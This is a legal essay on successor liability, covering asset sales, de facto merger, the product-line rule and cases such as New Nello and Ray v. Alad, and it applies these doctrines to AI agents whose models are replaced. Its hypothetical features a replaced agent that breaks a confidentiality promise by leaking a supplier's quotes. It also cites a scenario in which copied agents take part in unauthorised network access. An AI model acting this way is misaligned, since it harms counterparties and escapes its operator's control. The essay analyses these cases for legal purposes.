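# Successor liability and state succession law as models for keeping AI commitments when the AI is replaced

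## What it means for a successor to inherit an obligation

Successor liability is the body of rules under which one company must meet obligations that another company took on. The closest equivalent in international law is state succession, in which one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory. It raises the same problem on a larger scale, because treaties and debts can outlast the states that agreed to them. In both fields, the predecessor is the party that took on the obligation, the successor is the party that later takes its place, and the counterparty is the party entitled to performance.

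AI systems have begun to raise a version of the same problem. Suppose a furniture maker hands its timber buying to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can compare quotes, write to suppliers and place orders without a person checking each step. In January the agent agrees that for two years it will offer every order to a particular sawmill first and will not show the mill's quotes to competitors. In return the mill takes 6% off its prices. In May the furniture maker's software supplier replaces the model inside the agent with a newer one. The agent keeps its name and email address, but it now forwards the mill's quotes to three rivals to get a better price. The mill protests that it had a two-year deal. Who has to keep the agreement for the remaining twenty months?

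Under present law, either the furniture maker has the obligation or nobody does, and replacing the model doesn't change that. This answer depends on the idea of legal personality, and it leaves out much of what the mill thought it was paying for.

### Why a company outlives its people

A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which get the status by registering under a statute. A company owes its own debts, so if the furniture maker borrows money, the lender ordinarily has a claim against the company but not against its shareholders or the manager who signed the papers.

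A company's debts belong to the company rather than to its staff or owners, so replacing those people doesn't change what it owes. Under what lawyers call perpetual succession, a company exists until a merger or formal winding-up ends it, regardless of who joins, leaves or dies. In the US Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall counted immortality and individuality among a corporation's most important properties, because they let a long series of people act as one. A firm that signed a 99-year lease in 1950 still owes the rent today, even if none of its original staff, owners or products remain. It is the same company because it has kept the same entry in the register, not because it resembles the firm of 1950. No statute gives an AI model such an entry.

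### Three ways to buy a business

An investor who wants the furniture business can get it by three routes, and the sawmill's position depends on which one the investor takes.

In a share sale, the investor buys the shares from the company's owners, and the company still owes its debt to the mill. The mill may notice only a new signature on the company's letters, unless its contract has a change-of-control clause, which lets a party end the contract when the other side's ownership changes.

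In a statutory merger, the furniture maker combines with another company, such as a larger manufacturer, and stops existing as a separate company. The surviving company automatically takes on all of the furniture maker's assets and liabilities by law, including liabilities nobody knew about at the time of the merger. The survivor therefore owes the mill whatever the furniture maker owed, though it may be deeper in debt than the furniture maker was.

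In an asset sale, the investor instead sets up a new company, which pays cash for the workshop, the machines, the brand and the order book. The old furniture maker still exists, with the cash but no business, and it still owes the mill. The new company normally owes the mill nothing unless it agreed to take over the contract. Similarly, someone who buys a used van does not take on the seller's unpaid rent, and the seller's creditors can seek payment from the money the van sold for. Even if the buyer does take over a contract, the seller stays liable until the other party agrees to release the seller, a step known as novation.

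That logic works well enough while the seller keeps the cash, but badly when the seller pays it out to its owners and dissolves. The same workers then make the same chairs under the same name, but the company that owed the money no longer exists. Courts have made exceptions for some of these cases, and much of successor liability law is an argument over how far those exceptions should reach.

### Identity, inheritance and kind of obligation

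Disputes about successors conflate questions that need separate answers. One is whether the party now refusing to perform is the same party that took on the obligation. After a share sale it is, so the company still owes its own debt and there is no obligation to inherit.

If the successor is a different party, the law may still make it liable for its predecessor's obligations. A merger statute makes it liable for all of them. The buyer in an asset sale is usually not liable, with some exceptions.

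A successor may inherit only some kinds of obligation. The kinds include contracts, liability in tort (the duty to compensate for harm, such as an injury from a collapsing chair), regulatory duties such as cleaning up polluted land, and, for states, treaties. One reason to treat them differently is that only some of the people owed had a chance to protect themselves. A sawmill that sold wood to the original company chose its customer and could have asked for a deposit or a change-of-control clause, while the person injured by the chair had no chance to bargain.

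The phrase "it's really the same business" is ambiguous. It can mean that the debtor never changed, in which case it still owes everything. It can also mean that a new debtor ought to pay as though it were the old one, in which case whether it has to may depend on the kind of obligation. Calling a new AI model "really the same model" is ambiguous in the same way.

### What changes when a model changes

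An AI model's behaviour depends first on its weights, the numbers that training sets. The operator, the person or company that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts, then adds a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every task) and often a memory (notes from earlier work). In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) trace an agent's goals to a mixture of several stages of training, system prompts, users' requests and accumulated memories, and argue that no human fully controls or observes the mixture. A "new model" can mean a change to almost any part of this mixture.

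Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on new examples, so the new model descends directly from the old one, though its behaviour may change a little or a lot. Training from scratch begins with random weights. The new model may share a developer, a name and much of its training text with the old one, but none of its weights come from the old one. Distillation falls between these. Developers train a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of an older one, so that it imitates the older model's behaviour without taking over its weights. A model lineage is a chain of models linked by steps like these, or just by replacement under one name.

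Copying a model leaves its weights unchanged but runs them in more places. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and brings in other companies' models to help. Months later, the FBI calls about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. They ask whether the original and its copies are one actor or eighteen. When a company splits in two, by contrast, documents record which half took on which debts.

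Changing the system prompt or memory leaves the weights as they were, but it could matter more to the sawmill than any of the other changes. The January promise was probably never in the weights, only in an email thread and perhaps in a line of the agent's memory. A completely new model that reads that line might keep the promise, while the old model would break it if its memory were wiped. Whether the promise is kept is therefore a separate question from whether the model is the same, and a legal test based only on the weights would miss this.

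### Who answers for an AI's promise today

English, Chinese and American lawyers start from much the same premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English private law applies to new technology, published its view on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Taskforce's reasoning begins from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so someone else must be responsible.

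The fullest recent US treatment of AI agents under agency law is a forthcoming article by Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the common law on agents and their principals. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews the article and largely agrees with it. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, and an agent needs assets because it can owe damages. Software has neither legal personality nor assets, and it does not gain them by becoming more sophisticated, since personality comes from a legislature's decision. DeMott therefore treats an AI agent as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and not as the legal agent of either.

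Others prefer to keep the word "agent". Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, making deployers responsible just as a company is responsible for contracts its human agents sign. In the sawmill case, both views lead to the same defendant. The instrument view is simpler because it doesn't require a court to decide whether the software exceeded its authority. An instrument also needs to understand very little, as shown by a Restatement illustration retold in McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024). A man trains his dog to walk into town and fetch beer, and the shopkeeper sends him the bill. When the dog starts making trips on its own, the owner still has to pay.

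Courts have so far held the operator liable in some cases and did not hold the provider liable in another. In an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*.

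The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, gave much more thorough reasoning in a judgment of May 2026. A consumer association had sued a cosmetic treatment company whose website chatbot described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. Neither had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by statistical calculation, so no human decision lay behind its answers. In the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court held that the chatbot was only a technical means of communication over which the company had sufficient control, and that its answers were the company's own conduct. The court found proof of control in the fact that the company quickly had the chatbot altered after the complaint, with a new prompt instruction and a keyword filter.

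Those repairs did not release the company from liability for the system it operated. In this field of German law, one violation creates a presumption that it will happen again, and normally only a written undertaking backed by a penalty removes it. The company had refused to give one. The ruling concerns misleading advertising, not the enforcement of promises, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision as of June 2026, although a California statute, AB 316, already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

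In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China declined to enforce a chatbot's promise to pay a user. The user, Liang, had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot produced a statement that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was incorrect, and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that an AI cannot make a binding declaration of its own, that no evidence showed the provider using the chatbot to convey a willingness to pay, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on this kind of output.

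The facts of the two cases explain most of the difference. The German company put its chatbot on its own website to win customers, while the Chinese provider offered a general tool with prominent warnings. But the courts also viewed consumers' trust differently. The Hamm judges thought many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes, while the Hangzhou court thought such trust unreasonable.

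The furniture maker's agent is much more like the German chatbot, or the dog. The company deployed it to make deals, and the mill had good reason to take its terms seriously. A court might still find the terms too vague to enforce, or hold that the mill knew a person had to approve them. But if the January agreement binds anyone, it binds the furniture maker, which is the same company in May as it was in January. The furniture maker probably couldn't blame its software supplier either, since the Hamm court held the cosmetic company responsible for the contractor that set up its chatbot.

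### Why the model still matters

Some operators already work this way. The start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and then put an AI agent named Luna in charge of it, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna handles hiring, pricing and dealings with suppliers, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports. But Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired, according to Fortune (2026). If Andon Labs changed Luna's model, it would still owe the same obligations to the landlord and staff.

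They would not necessarily keep it if Andon Labs sold the shop. Operators merge, sell their assets and go bankrupt like other companies, and a promise that an AI agent made on an operator's behalf is then subject to the ordinary law of successor liability, including its exceptions. The buyer may find it harder than usual to learn what it is taking on, because the promise may exist only in a message log that no employee has read.

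The other difficulty would remain even if the operator never changed. The sawmill cut its prices in return for first refusal on orders and discretion about its quotes, because the agent it dealt with in January seemed likely to honor those terms. If the sawmill can prove a loss, it can recover money from the furniture maker, but its claim does not make the new model act as the old one did. The people who could arrange that may not know the promise exists.

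Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that bear on the mill's problem. "Thin" identification ties each action of an AI to a human principal, which gives the mill somebody to sue. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting, separate actors with coherent goals, so that a counterparty or a court can tell one from another. They oppose the legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They argue that agents already make countless decisions that no human reviews, so holding only humans liable will sometimes fail to change what the agents do. Their case for sanctioning AI systems directly assumes that such systems will respond to sanctions, which is open to doubt. The mill only needs to know, before it cuts its price by 6%, whether the agent that writes to it in May will treat its quotes as the agent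 did in January, because damages cannot take those quotes back from three competitors.

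## New Nello v. CompressAir: when the buyer of a business owes its debts

The buyer in an asset sale generally does not owe the seller's debts, but American courts recognize four traditional exceptions. A dispute over unpaid pipework in South Bend, Indiana, led to one of the clearest recent rulings on two of them.

### The unpaid pipework

Nello Corporation made utility and cellphone towers, and four senior officers owned at least 95% of its shares. In 2016 it began moving its scattered operations to South Bend, which took longer and cost more than planned. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in *New Nello Operating Co., LLC v. CompressAir* (2021), by that autumn Nello had little cash and owed more than $10 million to Fifth Third Bank, $3.4 million to the lender Live Oak Capital and $1.4 million to the city. It also owed CompressAir, a contractor that had installed compressed-air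 and oxygen piping in the South Bend building. The job cost more than $87,000, and about $39,000 was still unpaid when CompressAir sued in March 2017.

By then Nello had defaulted on its bank loan. Fifth Third held a first lien on Nello's assets, so it had the right to be repaid from them before any other creditor. Live Oak, which ranked behind the bank, feared losing its investment and approached a private-equity firm. The firm estimated that Nello's assets would fetch about $3.1 million in a liquidation, and it bought the loan from the bank for about $3.7 million. It then set up one company to hold the loan and a subsidiary, New Nello Operating, to run the business.

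In November 2017 the new companies acquired Nello's assets through a strict foreclosure, a procedure in which a borrower surrenders the property securing a loan and the lender keeps it in full or partial settlement of the debt, without a court sale. The agreement listed the old debts that New Nello would take on because it considered them necessary for continuing the business, and the debt to CompressAir was not among them.

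An outsider would hardly have noticed the change. New Nello kept about 90% of the staff, including all four officers, and stayed in the same building. According to the ruling on the first appeal, *New Nello Operating Co., LLC v. CompressAir* (Judge Mathias, 2020), it also traded as "Nello", kept the old website and gave its founding date as 2002. It did not announce the change, for fear of upsetting the market. It paid the four officers about $25,000 that the old company owed them and released them from their personal guarantees of the bank loan. In October the chief financial officer, one of the four, was still discussing a payment plan with CompressAir and never mentioned the transaction. CompressAir won a judgment for $44,689.66 on 1 December and learned only afterwards that the old company was an empty shell.

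CompressAir then asked the trial court to make New Nello pay, and won there and on the first appeal. The Indiana Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The old and new companies had nearly everything in common, but no shareholder of the old Nello held any stake in the new companies. The court held that neither of the exceptions CompressAir relied on could apply without some continuity of ownership.

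### The four exceptions

Courts in most US states use much the same four tests to decide whether a buyer of assets owes the seller's debts. The buyer owes them if it agreed to take them on, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors. The Supreme Court of Ohio gave a much-cited statement of these tests for contract debts in *Welco Industries, Inc. v. Applied Companies* (1993), in an opinion by Chief Justice Moyer.

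Vickers paid about $8.3 million in cash for the business of Welco Industries. *Welco Industries, Inc. v. Applied Companies*, Cane's summary of the case, lists the Welco name, plant, machinery, inventory, patents and goodwill among the assets. Vickers took on some of Welco's liabilities but expressly refused those owed to Applied Companies under particular contracts. It then carried on the business as Vickers-Welco, and the seller renamed itself Wesche Electric. Applied claimed that Welco had broken its contracts and tried to collect from Vickers, but failed under all four exceptions.

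A buyer can assume a seller's debt in writing or by its conduct. Chambers' *Successor Liability in Ohio Asset Acquisitions* (2026) describes an Ohio buyer that paid 14 monthly instalments on the seller's debt to an accountant. A court held that the buyer had impliedly assumed the rest of the debt by making these payments. Another Ohio buyer purchased the seller's warranty list, and a court held that this alone did not make it liable on the warranties. Frantz Ward's *Buyer Beware* (2018) reports a case in which general wording in a purchase agreement bound the buyer of a tyre business to the seller's five-year contract for uniforms. Vickers avoided this risk by excluding the Applied contracts by name.

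A *de facto merger* is a transaction that has the effect of a merger although nobody filed merger papers. Moyer gave four hallmarks: the business and its staff continue; the seller's shareholders become shareholders of the buyer, because the buyer pays in stock; the seller quickly dissolves; and the buyer takes on the liabilities it needs to keep operating. Vickers's purchase lacked the second and third, because Vickers had paid cash and Welco still existed under its new name. In the case of the accountant's 14 instalments, the court also found a de facto merger, because the business had moved to a new company for no apparent payment and the principal owner was the same.

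*Mere continuation* applies when the company itself, and not just its business, has survived as a new legal entity. Typically the same people own the buyer and the seller, and a suspiciously low price is further evidence. Chambers cites *WRK Rarities v. United States* (2016), in which a company's sole shareholder moved nearly all its assets, without adequate payment, into a new company that he also owned and ran. The new company was liable. But some overlap may not be enough. In *Kuempel Service v. Zofko* (1996), one of the old company's principals set up a new one with the same premises, the same telephone number and some of the same shareholders. The new company had its own assets and served a different market, and it was not liable for the old company's debt.

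To decide whether a sale was fraudulent, courts look for an inadequate price and a lack of good faith. In *Per-Co v. Great Lake Factors* (2007), the owners of a factoring business, which buys other firms' unpaid invoices, lost on this ground after they moved its assets into a new company for too little money in order to keep creditors away. A buyer was not liable on this ground when it bought at a public auction that the state had authorised to recover its own money from the seller. The trial judge in the Nello case also rejected fraud, finding that the firm chose the best of several bad options.

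Pennsylvania adds a fifth exception, for sales without adequate payment in which nobody provided for the seller's creditors. In most states a low price instead counts as evidence for one of the other four.

### Contract claims and the price of certainty

Applied's best argument was that Vickers-Welco had the same plant, officers, employees and products as Welco. By 1993 some courts accepted such evidence in suits by people injured by defective products, and a few had gone further and adopted the product-line rule. Moyer refused to extend this more generous approach to contracts. He reasoned that tort law rests largely on public policy but contract law rests mainly on what the parties intended, and Vickers had plainly intended not to take on this debt. If shared features were enough to override that intention, buying assets would differ little from buying shares. Buyers would then become wary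 of purchasing assets, which companies often sell to raise cash for their debts.

Langdon (1995), in *Ohio Upholds Traditional Exception to General Rule of Corporate Successor Nonliability*, similarly thought that the broader test would have deprived Ohio of the advantages of cash-for-assets sales. Unlike CompressAir, Applied also had somebody else to sue, because Welco still existed, under the name Wesche, and had a parent company.

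Justice A. William Sweeney dissented, joined by one colleague. He would have considered whether management, staff, premises and assets continued, whether the buyer took on the seller's ordinary business obligations, and whether it presented itself as the same enterprise. He also opposed requiring the seller to dissolve, because a seller could get around that requirement just by keeping an empty company in existence. New Nello would very probably have lost under his test, because it kept the seller's staff, building and founding date and took on the debts that were useful to it.

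### Why the Indiana court required a common owner

The Indiana Supreme Court started from the purpose of the exceptions, which is to stop the owners of a failing business from arranging a transfer that leaves its creditors with nothing while the same owners run what amounts to the same business through a new company. If the old owners have no stake in the new company, they have not done this. Judge Bowes (2026) explained the traditional exceptions in the same way in a March dissent in the Pennsylvania case *Burnley v. Loews Hotel*. The general rule protects genuine arm's-length deals, and the exceptions catch people who use corporate formalities to escape legitimate debts.

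A second argument, made by the federal appeals court in *Bud Antle v. Eastern Foods* (1985), is that liability belongs to the corporate entity and not to the kind of business it runs. The entity and its shareholders decide what happens to its assets and whether it pays its debts. When a stranger buys the whole business for cash, there are still two entities, and each owes its own debts. On this view, a company can transfer its workforce, the sign over its door and its website to a buyer without transferring its debts.

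The Indiana judges also reasoned that CompressAir, as an unsecured creditor, would have received nothing if Fifth Third itself had foreclosed. The bank was owed more than $10 million, and the assets had an estimated liquidation value of $3.1 million, so even a sale at three times the estimate would have left nothing over. Making New Nello pay would have penalised it for keeping the business open and the staff employed.

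This comparison is persuasive on the facts, but it does little to show that common ownership should be decisive. If the old officers had kept a 20% stake in New Nello, CompressAir would have been no worse off than in a foreclosure by the bank. The comparison is about creditors who rank behind a large secured loan. The court seems to have recognised the difference, because it left open whether a de facto merger can ever arise from a strict foreclosure, how much overlap in ownership is needed, and whether overlap alone would be enough.

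### The case for looking at the business instead

The Indiana Court of Appeals had viewed the same facts very differently a year earlier. Judge Mathias treated continuity of ownership as one factor among several and held that its absence was not "fatal" to a de facto merger. He gave considerable weight to the management team continuing in its old roles, and New Nello had taken on the debts it found useful. The old company had never formally dissolved, but it had no assets and existed in name only. He cited a 1915 Indiana railway case, which held that a company that takes all of another's property and leaves it a "paper organization" owes the other company's debts, at least up to the value of what it took.

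His approach fits what a supplier can observe. CompressAir could not know who held shares in which company, but it could see the same people in the same building, and one of them was still negotiating with it. But nearly every rescue of a failing business looks like this. A buyer wants the trained staff, the customers and the name, and it pays the suppliers it cannot do without. If those facts were enough to create liability, anyone rescuing a business would have to budget for all its unpaid bills, and some would let it close instead. Weil's *An Asset Purchase That Wasn’t*, a law firm's commentary on the 2020 decision, objected that an exception this wide could leave little of the general rule that a buyer of assets does not owe the seller's debts.

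A better objection to the final result is that the four officers benefited even though they lost their shares, which were probably worthless by then. They kept their jobs, collected what the company owed them and escaped personal guarantees on a loan of more than $10 million. The Supreme Court listed the release of the guarantees among the facts but gave it no weight in its reasoning. A strict test of share ownership does not count such benefits.

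### Pennsylvania's looser version

Pennsylvania also requires continuity of ownership in contract cases, but its courts will look beyond shares to find it. The state's Supreme Court was divided in the leading case, *Fizzano Brothers Concrete Products, Inc. v. XLN, Inc.* (2012). McCaffery wrote the majority opinion and Saylor wrote a dissent.

Fizzano Brothers, a maker of concrete products, had paid $66,818.25 for business software and related services but never got the software running. The supplier's four founders and shareholders then sold their shares to a company called XLN for $5.42 million, $5.1 million of it in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay later. They were to keep ownership of the software until XLN had paid the notes in full. Because this was a share sale, XLN accepted that it had taken on the supplier's liabilities. Three years later XLN sold almost everything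 to a third company, XLNT. The four founders renegotiated their notes with XLNT, and the two principal ones took senior jobs there. An intermediate court held that XLNT owed Fizzano nothing because XLNT and XLN had no shareholder in common.

McCaffery rejected that reasoning as too mechanical. A contract case requires "some sort of" continuing ownership interest, but Pennsylvania's merger statute lets shareholders exchange their shares for "obligations" of the surviving company. A de facto merger could hardly require more than an actual merger, so the founders' notes might count as a continuing interest. He said courts should also look at the whole chain of transactions, not only the last sale. The majority sent the case back without deciding whether XLNT had to pay. Saylor objected that the test was too loose for people planning a purchase. He also objected that XLNT's shareholders were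 independent of the seller and that XLNT had paid more than $250,000 as part of the price.

The looser test makes it harder to defeat a creditor's claim by leaving the old owners' names off the share register. In an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Lavelle* (1989), the sole owner of a waste-hauling company held no shares in its successor, but his family owned the new company and his salary there was much higher than that of the other officer, his son. The court treated him as an undisclosed owner.

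*Campbell v. WeCare Organics LLC* (Olson, 2025), decided in February 2025, limited this flexibility in a waste hauler's suit over unpaid bills. The buyer, Denali Water Solutions, had paid the seller's founder cash for his interest and given him a three-year executive contract, which the trial judge treated as continuing ownership. As the law firm Stradley Ronon explains, the appeal court disagreed, because the contract gave the founder no equity in Denali and was not by itself an ownership interest. By that reasoning, the Nello officers' jobs would probably not have been enough in Pennsylvania either, though their released guarantees might have made the question closer. The appeal court sent the case back for further proceedings six years after the hauler sued, which lends some support to Saylor's worry about certainty.

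Pennsylvania differs from Indiana on foreclosures too. Its Supreme Court held in *Continental Insurance v. Schneider* (2005) that an unsecured creditor may pursue the buyer even after a commercially reasonable foreclosure sale, if the creditor can prove one of the exceptions.

### Buying every liability, including the place of trial

When a buyer expressly agrees to take on everything, a creditor doesn't need to look for common owners. But it may still have trouble finding a court that can hear the claim. New York's highest court addressed that problem in *Lelchook v. Société Générale de Banque au Liban SAL*, an April 2024 opinion by Judge Halligan.

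The claimants were 21 US citizens harmed by Hizbollah rocket attacks on Israel in 2006, and the estate and family of another who was killed. They alleged that the Lebanese Canadian Bank had moved millions of dollars for Hizbollah through a correspondent bank in New York. Those transfers gave New York courts specific personal jurisdiction over the bank, meaning the power to decide claims connected with what it had done in New York. In June 2011 a Beirut bank, Société Générale de Banque au Liban (SGBL), bought all of the Lebanese Canadian Bank's assets and liabilities for $580 million. By 2017 the Lebanese Canadian Bank described itself as defunct and insolvent. The claimants sued SGBL in New York, and SGBL replied that it had done nothing there itself and had not merged with the Lebanese Canadian Bank.

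Halligan held that a buyer of all assets and all liabilities also inherits the seller's exposure to New York's courts, even without a merger. A sophisticated buyer investigates what it is buying, can see where lawsuits are likely, and can bargain for a lower price. SGBL had ample warning, since victims had sued the Lebanese Canadian Bank in 2008 and the US Treasury had named it a money-laundering concern four months before the sale. Under the opposite rule, a company could sell its assets to a buyer beyond the court's reach and leave its victims to pursue the money abroad. In 2006 the same court rejected the product-line rule for buyers who had not assumed the seller's liabilities, partly because the price of a business already includes its goodwill.

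In *Lelchook v. Société Générale de Banque au Liban S.A.L* (2025), the Second Circuit held that this result also satisfies the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, because SGBL had deliberately bought liabilities that arose in New York and should have foreseen a lawsuit there. On 27 April 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling (Simson, 2026, *Justices Turn Away Lebanese Bank Terrorism Suit*). SGBL must now defend the case in New York, but no court has yet decided whether the Lebanese Canadian Bank was liable for the attacks.

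Few buyers agree to take on every liability, so the direct effect may be small. In *Is 'Successor Jurisdiction' About To Become a Thing?* (2026), New York litigator Stuart Riback raises the harder case of a buyer that takes a single division, or everything except a few debts. Halligan had weighed the parties' expectations, their incentives and the effect on injured people, none of which depends on the buyer taking everything. Riback expects claimants to argue that the same considerations can make a buyer liable even where none of the four exceptions applies, though he acknowledges that *Lelchook* may prove to be a one-off, driven by distaste for a bank accused of financing terrorism.

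## Ray v. Alad: defective products made by a company that no longer exists

Unlike CompressAir and Applied, Herbert Ray had not chosen to do business with the seller. On 24 March 1969, he fell from a ladder that he said was defective while working for a contractor in a laundry room at the University of California, Los Angeles. The company that made the ladder had sold its business the previous July and dissolved in August. Ray sued the buyer, and his case produced the product-line rule, under which a buyer that keeps making the seller's product line is liable for defects in units the seller made.

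### A ladder company changes hands

The seller, Alad Corporation, made specialty ladders and was well regarded by commercial and industrial users. According to *Ray v. Alad Corp* (Supreme Court of California, 1977), Alad sold its factory, equipment, stock, trade name and goodwill to Lighting Maintenance on 1 July 1968 for just over $207,000. Alad received $70,000 at once and a promissory note for almost $114,000. The rest covered closing expenses and payments to Alad's principal shareholders, Mr and Mrs Hambly, for consulting and for a promise not to compete for 42 months.

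The contract also required Alad to dissolve as soon as practical and to help the buyer set up a new company with the same name. On 30 August, California's Secretary of State received one certificate dissolving the old Alad and another changing the name of the buyer's new company from Stern Ladder Company to Alad Corporation.

Customers had little chance of noticing the change of ownership. The factory closed for about a week to count stock, then the same workers resumed making ladders from the same designs. The ladders had a new logo but still carried the Alad name. Nobody from Lighting Maintenance had ever made a ladder, so Mr Hambly, who had managed the old company, stayed for about six months as a paid consultant. The old sales staff worked from the old customer list, and nobody told the outside representatives to mention the change.

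The buyer agreed to pay for materials already on order and to fill unfinished orders. The two sides never specifically discussed who would pay if a ladder the seller had already made hurt somebody.

### Why the traditional exceptions failed

The trial court gave judgment for the new Alad without a trial, and the Supreme Court of California agreed that none of the four traditional exceptions applied. The new company had not agreed, even by implication, to accept liability for ladders the old one had made, and nobody suggested that the sale was meant to cheat creditors. The sale was not a merger in substance, because the buyer had paid cash, which the old company's creditors could have claimed. The new company was also not a mere continuation of the old one, because nobody called the price inadequate and Ray could not show that the two shared an officer, director or shareholder.

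Ray argued that keeping the same staff, products and public identity should be enough to make the new Alad liable. The court rejected this as a general rule for corporate debts, so a supplier with an unpaid bill would have lost to the new Alad, just as CompressAir lost to New Nello. The court made an exception only for defective products.

That exception builds on strict liability, the rule that a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it took every care. The usual justification is that an injury can ruin the victim, while the manufacturer can insure against it and add the premium to the price of everything it sells. The court gave three reasons why the same justification covers a company that has taken over the manufacturer's business.

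### The lost claim against the maker

One reason was that the sale had virtually destroyed Ray's remedy against the company that made the ladder. The old Alad had paid its known debts and distributed the rest to its shareholders. California law allowed this because it required a dissolving company to provide for known debts but not for future injuries. A supplier with an unpaid bill in August 1968 could have claimed before the money was distributed, but Ray could not, because he had not yet fallen. He could still have won a judgment against the empty company, but he would have had almost no prospect of collecting it from former shareholders or directors. The old company's insurance was unlikely to help either, since product liability policies usually cover only accidents that happen while the policy is in force.

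All this explains why Ray needed a defendant, but not why that defendant should have been the new Alad. Wisconsin's Supreme Court made this objection in *Fish v. Amsted Industries* (1985), and Judge Read adopted it for the New York Court of Appeals in *Semenetz v Sherling & Walden, Inc* (2006): the lost remedy is "merely a statement of the problem". It is also doubtful that the sale caused the loss. If the Hamblys had closed the factory, auctioned the machines and dissolved the company, Ray would have been no better off and would have had no successor to sue. His loss came from the dissolution and from a statute that let shareholders take everything. But the new Alad was in a weaker position than most buyers, because its purchase contract required the dissolution.

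Ray had also sued the governing body of the university, which owned the ladder and the laundry room. The court did not discuss whether that claim was worth anything. It did observe that if injured people could sue the shop that sold them the product, the shop would bear the loss, because it could no longer recover from the manufacturer.

### Judging and spreading the risk

The court also thought the new Alad could cover the cost of injuries as the old one had. The new company had the design records, the factory workers and, for a while, Mr Hambly's advice, so it could estimate how many old ladders might fail. It could then insure against the claims or save for them, and recover the cost through the price of new ladders.

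This works for a large manufacturer with steady sales, but much less well for a small one, as the California Court of Appeal's *Lundell v. Sidney Machine Tool Co* (1987) shows. In 1974, John and Mary Sherbondy paid $90,000 for some drawings, patterns and parts for Sidney lathes, which nobody had made since 1964. They traded under the old name, Sidney Machine Tool Company, but only sold replacement parts, and John was the sole employee. In 1981, Dan Lundell injured his hand on a Sidney lathe built in 1956 and claimed $500,000. The claim was more than five times what the Sherbondys had paid for the business, and they had no buyers of new lathes to share the cost.

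The court ruled for the Sherbondys. It held that an injured person must satisfy all three parts of the reasoning in *Ray*, and that the buyer must have played some role in destroying the remedy against the maker. Using the old name was not enough by itself to make them liable. Sidney's business had passed through several owners, one of whom had liquidated it, long before the Sherbondys became involved.

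*Lundell* protects the smallest buyers, but a firm with twenty employees that still makes the product could remain liable. The Wisconsin judges doubted that small manufacturers could get insurance for products that another company had made. They also pointed out that a small firm can't simply raise its prices when it competes with large ones. The new Alad's competitors didn't have to insure ladders made by the old Alad.

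### The burden that came with the name

The court's last reason was fairness. The new Alad had deliberately, though legitimately, traded on the old company's reputation. The old company could not have enjoyed that reputation without being liable for its ladders, so the court thought that a buyer who took the benefit should also take the burden. Otherwise the seller could charge more for a business free of future claims, distribute the money and dissolve.

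Judge Read objected that this makes the buyer pay twice for goodwill already in the price. New Jersey's Supreme Court had answered a similar worry about prices when it adopted the product-line rule in *Ramirez v. Amsted Industries* (1981). The New Jersey Superior Court later summarised the answer as being that the seller's assets were already exposed to such claims, so a price that reflects the claims is more accurate.

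Both arguments can be right, depending on when the sale took place. A buyer who knows the rule can offer less. But the new Alad's parent agreed its price in 1968, nine years before the court announced the rule, and could hardly have bargained for a discount. In an article in the file on the Alaska State Legislature's *House Bill No. 13 Successor Liability for Product Liability* (2003), a lawyer made the same complaint about a later Alaskan ruling. The lawyer argued that all of the judges' justifications supported the new rule only for future sales, yet they applied it to a completed sale.

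### Following the business instead of the product

The main alternative to the product-line rule, the continuity-of-enterprise approach, goes back to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Alphonse Cyr, Jr. And Arlene Cyr v. B. Offen & Co., Inc* (1974). Alphonse Cyr and Richard Couture, junior workers at a printing plant, climbed into the gas-fired drying ovens of a press to clean its rollers. The head pressman, who had meant them to do the job later, started the press. The burners came on automatically and ignited the cleaning solvent. Cyr was badly hurt, and Couture died several weeks later.

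Bernard Offen's business made the ovens and sold them in 1959. After he died in 1962, key employees and one outside investor bought the business from his estate through a new company, with the employees holding 70% of the shares. The contract gave them nine years to pay and required them to run the business in substantially the same way during that time. It also excluded any liability in tort. The new company did not tell customers about the change and advertised itself as a forty-year-old business.

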